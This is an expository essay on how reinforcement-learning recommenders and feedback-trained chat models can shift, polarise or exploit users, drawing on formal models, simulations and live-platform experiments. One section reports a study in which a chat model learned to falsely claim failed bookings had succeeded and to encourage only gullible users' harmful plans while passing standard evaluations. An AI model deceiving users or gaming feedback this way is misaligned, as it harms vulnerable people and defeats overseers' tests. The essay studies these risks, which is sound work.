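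The charge of paternalism is that ethicists are substituting their own view of how users should spend their time for the users' view. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that paternalism at least takes a person's interests into account, whereas a company that addicts people disregards them. That may show that addicting people is worse, but it doesn't make paternalism acceptable. Reflective endorsement is a better answer, since it holds the system to the user's own standard. But someone must still decide which of a user's choices counts as reflective, for example when the user sets a limit on Sunday morning and overrides it on Tuesday night. Some remedies avoid this problem by giving people more choices. Bhargava and Velasquez suggest leaving addictive features off until users turn them on and making accounts easier to delete, and Greene and colleagues raise the idea of letting users help to specify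 the reward.

The most serious objection is that this analysis lists possible harms without estimating how likely they are. Greene and colleagues write mostly about what RL "may" or "could" do, and their dangers range from distracting adverts to the erosion of democracy. Such a list can grow without limit, and a company that investigated everything on it would have no time for the harms already happening. The list can also omit important harms. Moral theory alone would not have revealed that people press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the flattery comes. Greene and colleagues do not present their list as forecasts, and they propose studying the dangers further in simulators and closed test environments.

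An item on the list becomes useful once someone can check it. "The system erodes autonomy" is too vague to check. A checkable version is "Among people who have tried to delete their accounts, more return under the new policy than under the old one", which specifies a group, a comparison and a result that would prove the worry unfounded. A company could test it with records it already keeps.

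## Formal models and simulated users

Formal models let investigators start before a company releases a new policy and can count how many people return under it. Investigators write down how a system earns its reward and how people respond to it, then work out whether the system would gain by changing those people. A simulation shows whether a particular learning algorithm learns to do so. With a model, investigators can also compare a policy trained on people it can change with the same policy trained on people it can't, which is impossible on a live service. Researchers built the founding models between 2020 and 2024. In 2025 and 2026, they added users who resist and asked which changes in a person are acceptable.

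### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* shows what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for features of the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dashed arrow into a square marks what the decision-maker knows. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) drew such a diagram for an RL system that recommends news and social media posts.

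In the simplest version, the system uses its record of a user's recent clicks to recommend an article. The user's response changes the record, and the system receives a reward if the user clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to show what this version leaves out. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for interests that the system cannot observe. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, since what people read affects what they care about.

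That arrow completes a path:

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → later reward

The path gives the system an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's interests, meaning its choices can affect its reward by changing those interests. If a particular change would raise the expected reward, the system has an *instrumental goal* to cause it. In that case, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". A trained system "exploits" the opportunity if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if its choices didn't affect anyone's interests.

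This definition compares behaviour, so nobody has to decide what the software intends. It is also very broad. A policy that shows pottery to football fans because people with two hobbies click more would count as tampering, although most of those fans would be pleased.

The diagram does not show how large an effect is, so finding the path is a reason to investigate further but is not evidence of harm. The diagram does distinguish planners from rankers. Changed interests affect only later rewards, so a system scored only on the next click has no such path.

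The diagram also helps to assess remedies. One proposal is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original interests, instead of the clicks it gets. That removes the incentive to change the user, but someone who became interested in politics independently would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

### A simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether an RL system would learn to tamper. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so a click 30 posts ahead keeps 97 per cent of its value. The system's only inputs are how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked.

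The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user begins by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. The "moderate left" user begins by clicking on 30 per cent of left-wing posts, 25 per cent of centrist ones and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist clicks on 40 per cent of centrist posts and 20 per cent of the rest. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

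They trained the recommender with Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and keeps correcting those estimates. They chose the basic version because, unlike the neural-network version common in industry, it provably converges on the best policy. They then ran 10,000 sessions with each user.

With left-wing users, the trained policy spent most of the first quarter of a session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. From then on it mainly showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The polarisation rule does not apply to centrists, and the policy gave the centrist user what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with four users who were not included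 in training.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude policy that recommends posts at random for the first third of a session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned a similar total reward. They find this troubling because the algorithm kept learning to polarise people when it could have done about as well otherwise. But the crude policy also polarises partisan users, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side and each one has that effect. This polarisation then raises the policy's reward, even though the policy does no planning.

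### When does planning pay?

A smaller example shows how far ahead a system must plan before changing a user becomes worthwhile. Suppose a moderate user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.5 and on divisive items with probability 0.4. After seeing one divisive item, the user clicks on divisive items with probability 0.8 from then on, but clicks on neutral items no more often than before. Each click earns the system 1 point.

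A one-step recommender compares 0.5 with 0.4 and picks the neutral item every time. A planner with an infinite horizon compares two streams of clicks:

Neutral items: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

Divisive items: 0.4 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² + … = 0.4 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ)

Divisive items are better for the planner if

0.4 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ) > 0.5 / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.4 − 0.4γ + 0.8γ > 0.5. This simplifies to 0.4γ > 0.1, so the planner picks divisive items once γ exceeds 0.25.

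The planner gives up a tenth of a click now to gain three tenths on every later item. With γ at 0.9, showing divisive items yields a discounted total of 7.6 clicks, while showing neutral ones yields 5. A system that counted clicks over only two items, without discounting, would still choose the divisive ones, by 1.2 clicks to 1. A short planning horizon is enough here because the user changes quickly and permanently.

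The threshold depends on how much the user changes. If q is the probability that the user clicks on a divisive item after the first one, the same algebra gives γ > 0.1 / (q − 0.4). With q at 0.6, γ must exceed 0.5. With q at 0.5 or below, no discount factor makes divisive items worthwhile.

### Reaching the same result without planning

If an adaptive ranker that predicts only the next click replaces the planner, it starts with neutral items but shows a random item 5 per cent of the time. Half of the random items are divisive, so someone who watches 200 clips a day will see about five divisive ones. The user clicks on the first with probability 0.4 and on the other four with probability 0.8, for 3.6 expected clicks out of five, or 72 per cent. When the company retrains the ranker overnight on everyone's data, the ranker learns that divisive items get more clicks than neutral ones, and the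 next day it shows them to everybody.

The ranker never took the future into account. Its new prediction is correct, because these users now click on divisive items more often. An engineer who looked only at prediction accuracy would conclude that the system was working well.

Planning matters more when changing the user takes sustained effort. If the change required ten divisive items in a row, random exploration would almost never produce the sequence. A planner with γ = 0.9 would still gain by showing all ten, but it would first have to learn of the effect from somewhere, such as an earlier system's logs.

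In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because individuals change or because less predictable users leave. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* if the algorithm learns to act on it.

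One test for hidden incentives is a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses half a point now and brings a full point in the next round. An agent with γ at 0 counts only the immediate reward, so it should always defect, and agents trained by a basic RL method almost always did. But in three runs out of five, a Q-learning agent with γ at 0 and 10 per cent exploration cooperated in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. Such an agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. It credits the present action with the benefit of the previous one. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will behave short-sightedly.

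Selection among short-sighted systems can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had cooperated in the past were scoring well, so the procedure copied them. In the "human-driven RL" that Gilbert and colleagues describe, engineers perform a similar kind of selection when they choose which ranker to keep.

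In a toy news recommender, this selection made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the environment so that interests would shift even without selection, and that their finding is that selection speeds up the shift. They also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier effects. This remedy largely worked in the simple games, but not in the news recommender.

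### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Limiting a system's foresight is not enough if short-sighted systems also change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposed that companies instead predict how a policy would change people and train it to avoid unwanted changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a working method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

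Researchers first train a model on logs of what an earlier recommender offered and what people chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and uses an assumed rule to predict choices from them. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones. To test a new policy, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated user, draw the user's choice from the model, add that choice to the user's history and repeat. This forecasts how the user's preferences would develop under an unreleased policy.

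To judge the forecast, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag policies that depart from them. One benchmark is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, which stands in for natural change. For each benchmark, they score the items people chose under the new policy by how much someone with the benchmark preferences would have valued them. Adding these two scores to the training objective penalises a policy for leading people towards things they would not otherwise have valued.

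The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The scores below are totals over a session of ten choices.

| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary RL produced the most engagement, with items that users would have found worthless under their original preferences. The one-step policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift and reduced engagement by 30 per cent compared with ordinary RL. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that measures its gains in fractions of a per cent would not. The reduction was 8 per cent compared with the one-step policy.

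Those figures come from training and testing with full knowledge of the simulated users. A company would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised RL policy served users' "natural" preferences, scoring it 2.05 when the true score was −1.09. An error in this direction could hide harm in a safety test. It probably arose because the policy led users into states that were rare in the logs.

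The benchmarks are also debatable. A random feed is hardly a natural environment, and measuring people against their initial preferences counts every new interest as a deviation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, and treat a flagged shift as a reason to investigate further.

### Chat assistants that single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a harm that can arise without planning or a change in anyone's preferences. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, repeating the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

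In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave the assistant poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, and some wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. When every simulated user rewarded approval, the model learned to approve.

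The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes suggested independence. The trained model encouraged the susceptible users' harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. It had learned to tell from the background notes which users would approve if it endorsed such plans. The result did not depend on describing anyone as gullible, because the model could also use other cues.

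Averages hide rare harms like this one. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

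These experiments looked only one or two exchanges ahead. Training over as many as ten exchanges was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour, so the experiments don't show what better long-horizon methods would do. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, but all the models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards.

No real users took part. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people reward harmful answers, which is plausible. It is less certain that those people's ratings would give a model a clear enough signal. In the simulation, susceptible users and other users rated answers according to separate instructions, whereas real people rate few answers and do so inconsistently. The general worry is still reasonable, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered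 users too much.

### Users who resist

Unlike the simulated users described so far, those in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) notice when their opinions drift too far and click less. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and, if they clicked, the position of the recommended item.

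Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and someone who strongly opposes a new law (−1) keeps getting articles in favour of it (1). If they read everything, their opinion settles at −0.14, close to neutral. If they stop reading, it returns to −1. Someone who cuts back only when the drift exceeds a chosen limit can stay within that limit and still read some of the articles.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a sequel by the same researchers, adds friends and makes clicking a matter of chance. Resisting then means giving up more reading, and it works less well. If reading everything would push the user past the limit, a run of clicks will eventually do so however much they have cut back, so they end up not clicking at all. Their friends keep reading. With the same weights, but with friends' opinions in place of the user's own current opinion, friends who also started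 at −1 settle at −0.14. The user, who has stopped reading, still ends up at −0.63 because the feed has changed their friends' opinions.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* examines whether users can instead train the system. In one example, a listener wants calm music for work but gets carried away by a favourite singer. The system earns more the longer people listen. If this listener would stay 60 minutes for the singer and 20 for calm music, they must refuse the singer more than two thirds of the time before recommending calm music earns the system more. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only users who look far enough ahead will do it. The system shapes the behaviour of the others to suit its own target. A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead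 users need to look.

Based on that finding, designers could add a "not now" button to an app and check whether people who press it get a different feed. People who are tired, young or prone to compulsive use remain exposed, because they are less likely to plan ten sessions ahead.

### From simulators to small sandboxes

Greene and colleagues' proposal to study RL in simulators and closed test environments suggests a two-stage procedure. A company would first run candidate policies against many kinds of simulated user, including very suggestible ones, and reject policies that exploit them. It could use Carroll and colleagues' forecasting method at this stage. The company would then try the remaining policies in a sandbox, a closed version of the service for a small group of volunteers. The volunteers would know what the system was designed to increase and could leave at any time, and the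 company would decide beforehand what would make it stop the trial.

The sandbox would be most useful for measuring the effects assumed in the simulator. In the divisive-items example, researchers could show one group a divisive item and another a neutral one, then compare how often each group clicks on the next divisive item. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4, about 20 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But a planner with γ at 0.9 would benefit from showing divisive items if they raised the rate from 0.4 to just over 0.51, and detecting that rise would take about 300 people in each group. The further ahead a system plans, the smaller the changes in users it can benefit from, so the more people the sandbox needs to detect them.

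Volunteers are not typical users, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to join or unable to consent. If 2 per cent of people are susceptible, a sandbox of 500 would contain about ten of them. People who know that a study is about manipulation may also be wary. Some tests would be wrong even with consent, such as letting a chatbot learn whether to encourage drug use. Williams and colleagues cite both ethical problems and cost as reasons for not using real people. Larger experiments on live services, including one on sleep reminders, can reach ordinary users whom a sandbox would miss.

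### The modeller decides how users change

The main weakness of these models is that researchers build in the user behaviour that makes tampering possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become more polarised when shown opposing views. If those views had made users more moderate, showing partisans posts they disliked would not have increased the policy's reward. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice.

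Reassuring results have the same weakness. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that everyone has an original opinion that they return to when they stop clicking. In their single-user model, a feed cannot do lasting damage to anyone who quits, but this follows from the assumption rather than from evidence about people.

The simulations are still not circular. Kasirzadeh and Evans put a polarisation rule into their simulated world, but the algorithm learned its strategy from clicks. They did not program it to identify a user's politics, show them content they disliked and then exploit their reaction. The experiment supports the claim that if users react in this way, this algorithm can learn to exploit it. It does not estimate how often real feeds do so.

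Learning the user model from data reduces the modeller's influence but does not remove it. Carroll and colleagues still had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, although their estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately made that rule somewhat wrong. A more demanding test would run one algorithm against several rival accounts of how people change. If a policy exploited users only under the account in which opposing views polarise them, the company would know to check in a sandbox whether this happens. If it exploited them under every account, the company would have good reason to change the policy straight away.

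### Which preference shifts are wrong?

Even a perfect forecast of how a feed will change someone would not show whether the change is bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with another Bob, who can become a conspiracy theorist. He would rate each conspiracy video at −100 before his conversion and at 100 afterwards.

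If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three videos earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. The same applies to RL recommenders, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If the system instead scores every video by Bob's initial ratings, it leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would show him conspiracy videos for ever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

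Carroll and colleagues add that one cannot tell from the mathematics whether the influence is good. If the activity were piano practice, which Bob hates until he can play, the numbers could be identical, yet most people would be glad that somebody had pushed him. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

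One of the cautious rules allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following this rule would often mean doing nothing. A feed also has no obvious way of doing nothing, since listing posts by date or at random affects people too. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and that designers should put limits on it. For example, a system should not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants and their long-term values, and the person should not regret the outcome.

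Kanwal and Tran measure regret from the point of view of the person's final preferences. Once converted, Bob has no regrets, so his conversion would pass that test. They also want limits on manipulation and on the spread of false beliefs, which might rule out the conspiracy videos whatever Bob came to think of them. But they offer a framework rather than a tested method, and someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

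Asking Bob before the feed has changed him would let his present self block changes to his future self. This would protect him from the conspiracy videos, but it would also have kept him from the piano.

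## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Anyone who models a feed has to make assumptions about how people respond to it. Experimenters on a live platform can measure the response by changing the feed for a random group of users and comparing that group with the rest. Large random groups start out alike, so a later difference between them is evidence that the change caused it. The largest published experiments concern adaptive rankers, so they provide little evidence about harms that arise only when a policy plans ahead.

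### A campaign to send people to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that people due to get these reminders used the app more.

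The platform has over 400 million daily users. Its adaptive ranker serves the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos at a time. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to a treatment group and 90 per cent to a control group. When someone in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a constant, b, to the score of every reminder clip:

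score = f(user, video, context) + b

The platform has not revealed the size of b. The boost did not guarantee that a clip would appear, and it stopped for each user once one had appeared. Each user therefore got at most one boosted clip, in a feed that serves a typical user about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues drew a random sample of 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from each group. The two halves were closely matched beforehand on gender, type of city, phone price and use of the app. During the campaign, 18.48 per cent of the treatment group received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26 per cent of the control group, who could still see the clips through ordinary ranking.

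Late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranker does not control, did not change. Late-night use was still 6.9 per cent higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed nearly 1 per cent higher for six weeks, but in three of those weeks the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

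Most of the treatment group never received a reminder. Assignment to that group raised late-night use by an average of 0.0574 standard deviations and exposure to reminders by 16.22 percentage points. To estimate the effect on people who received a reminder because of the boost, Luo and colleagues divided the first figure by the second (0.0574 / 0.1622). The result was an increase of 0.354 standard deviations, or about 93 per cent of average late-night use. This assumes that assignment affected people only through the reminders.

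### What the ranker may have learned

Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call forced exploration. If the ranker underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it shows them few and collects little data that could correct the estimate. The boost puts a video in their feed in which a celebrity tells them to go to bed. When they watch it, the ranker starts to show them more of what celebrity fans enjoy, and they stay longer despite its message.

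Their mathematical model shows why the change could last. Let θ be the user's true taste for celebrity videos, from 0 to 1, and m the ranker's estimate of it. New data move the estimate a fraction ω of the way towards the truth, a shift of ω × |θ − m|. The ranker changes the feed only if this shift exceeds a threshold Δ, which represents the effort of updating. Suppose θ is 0.9, m is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1. If routine viewing gives an ω of 0.1, the shift is only 0.04, so the feed stays the same. If the response to a boosted clip raises ω to 0.5, the shift is 0.2, so the feed changes. When the boost ends, the ranker keeps its better estimate.

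The changes in people's feeds fit this account. The shares of games, anime, sports and celebrity videos rose in the treatment group, while those of news, music and books fell, and these changes lasted for the next eight weeks. Categories that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most.

The clips might instead have worked as adverts that increased people's taste for celebrities. If so, people should have become more likely to watch celebrity-related videos in particular when the feed offered them. But they became slightly more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, and the increase had no statistically clear link to celebrity content. This counts against the advertising explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the estimated link was positive and imprecise. Luo and colleagues also can't rule out that the clips made people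 fonder of the whole app, although that is less likely because live-stream viewing didn't change.

Another test divided users into five groups by how many celebrity videos the ranker had shown them before the campaign. The ranker should have had the most to learn about users in the middle groups. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by 1.13 per cent in the second-highest group, by 1.71 per cent in the third-highest, by 0.62 per cent in the two lowest, and hardly at all in the highest. However, the effect in the highest group did not differ significantly from the effect in any other group, so this test adds little support.

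### Can one clip do that much?

A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 2.18 per cent rise is 2.4 minutes. If the whole rise came from the people who received a clip because of the boost, each of them spent roughly an extra quarter of an hour a day on the app, which is a large increase to attribute to one short video with a message to leave.

Chance is not a credible explanation for the effect on late-night use, which was about 15 times its standard error in the weekly data, with one observation per user. People who did not open the app at night during the campaign, and so could not get the boost, showed no effect.

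If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, people's response to a single clip altered hundreds of later recommendations. But the measured changes in the feed were small. Scaled up to the people who received a clip because of the boost, they amount to about four more games videos and less than one more celebrity video per day, out of 400. Changes that small seem unlikely to nearly double late-night use. The ranker may also have chosen better videos within each category, but the rate at which people watched what it recommended rose by only about 1 per cent across the treatment group.

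The effect on late-night use halved in the week after the campaign, although the boost had already stopped for everyone who had received a clip. Part of the initial rise may therefore have come from something short-lived, such as curiosity about the celebrities.

Two more groups would have helped to show why use rose. One could have received clips of the same celebrities talking about something other than sleep. The other could have received the sleep reminders while the platform kept the group's responses out of the ranker's training data. Without these groups, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign raised use and weaker evidence that the ranker's learning was the reason.

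The experiment measured app use, not welfare. Some people may have lost sleep, while others may have been awake anyway and switched from another app. Among people who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only borderline significant. The reminders may have deterred a few people who rarely stayed up and increased late-night use among those who often did.

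### Experiments on political feeds

Outsiders can change what appears on a volunteer's screen, even though they cannot add a term to a platform's ranking formula. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension. The extension intercepts posts before the user sees them, identifies the relevant ones, and moves or edits them. This method doesn't need the company's cooperation, but it works only on the web version of a service, and most people use social media on their phones.

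Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used the technique on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week after a three-day baseline, the extension moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Each change had its own control group. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

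People who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth than their control group. People who saw more hostile posts rated them 2.5 points lower than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that run from nearly 0 to about 4 points for the first and about 5 for the second. In surveys within the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4, but Piccardi and colleagues found no difference in emotions in a survey after the experiment. They also found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

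A longer experiment also produced small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some moved constructive posts up, one added news from reliable sources, and another added posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Among 9,386 users, the five rankings together reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly users felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2.

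Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They had registered ten main outcomes in advance. Even if none had changed, ten independent tests would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level. The result for hostility was significant at that level but not at a stricter one, so it would be fragile on its own. However, all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found something similar.

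The new rankings also made people's reported experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The researchers had designed these rankings to do good, and found the drawback because they asked users about their experiences as well as their politics.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm, whereas the earlier experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. In 2023, the team paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events became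 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Partisanship, hostility between parties and well-being did not change detectably.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they could still see in a chronological feed. This might explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored the chronological feed, found no effect on political attitudes. An experiment that removes an algorithm can miss harm that the algorithm has already done.

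The asymmetry may instead come from differences between the two groups, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much control they like.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of RL. The researchers' own rankings followed fixed rules instead of learning to increase a reward, and the comparison of X's two feeds tested all the differences between them at once. The experiments do show that changing a ranking can alter people's feelings or opinions, so preference shift is not just an assumption made in models. However, the measured shifts are far smaller than those in the simulations.

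### How an average hides harm

Suppose a new policy causes 0.2 per cent of users to lose two hours of sleep a night and leaves everyone else unaffected. On a service with 400 million users, 800,000 people would lose that sleep, but the average across all users would fall by only 14.4 seconds a night.

Such a fall would be hard to detect in an experiment. If sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of one hour, each group would need about a million people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14.4-second difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Even if experimenters detected it, a manager would probably not act on an average loss of 14 seconds.

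Counting the people who are badly affected works better. Suppose 1 per cent of the control group sleeps at least two hours less than usual, and the policy raises this to 1.2 per cent. About 43,000 people per group would be enough to detect the rise, and the finding would be much harder to dismiss. But someone has to choose the threshold beforehand, which requires some idea of what the harm might be.

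Interpreting the sleep-reminder experiment raises the same problem. The extra late-night use might be spread evenly among everyone who received a clip, or a tenth of them might have stayed up for hours. Comparing averages cannot distinguish these cases, but the platform could do so by comparing how many people in each group spent more than, say, two hours on the app after 1 a.m.

**Subgroup analysis** estimates the effect separately for different kinds of user, and can reveal a harm when experimenters know roughly which users to look at. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which random videos replaced the algorithm's choices. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 per cent on average, but the fall came mainly from people with a strong interest in toxic posts, who used the platform less. When they did find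 toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before. In the paper's simulations of partly random feeds, lower engagement greatly reduced these users' sharing of toxic posts only when at least 80 per cent of the feed was random.

Experimenters should define subgroups by what people did before the experiment. Luo and colleagues first defined their "never-night" users by behaviour during the campaign, which the campaign could have changed, so they repeated the analysis with people who had avoided the app at night in the week before the campaign. Experimenters should also limit the number of subgroups. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent. A surprising result in one subgroup is a good reason to run another experiment on similar people.

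Outside researchers rarely have enough participants to detect harms that affect only a small share of users. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of user they compared, but a harm to 0.2 per cent of people would have affected only two or three of their participants. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between subgroups, though the shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents. Companies have enough users to find rare harms if they choose to look for them.

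### Long tests and holdout groups

A company can look for harms that develop slowly by keeping a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. This *holdout group* shows how people would have fared without the change. It would help detect the late-night habits that a one-week trial misses. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, and infer that their six-month experiment probably measured the effect after this adjustment.

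People drop out of long experiments. In the six-month study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey got only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the groups had lost different kinds of people. But on a live service, users harmed by a policy may delete the app, which improves the average outcome among those who remain. A company should keep counting everyone it originally assigned, even if they leave, and ask some of those who leave for their reasons.

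Members of a holdout group may also have used a similar system for years before the test, and it may already have changed their habits and the accounts they follow, as on X. Assigning new users to groups when they sign up avoids this problem on the service being tested, though they may bring habits from other services.

Keeping a holdout group on the old version can become unethical. If the new version turns out to be safer, the company is leaving that group exposed to more harm to get a more precise estimate, and should move them to the new version once the benefit is clear.

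### When the system learns from its own test

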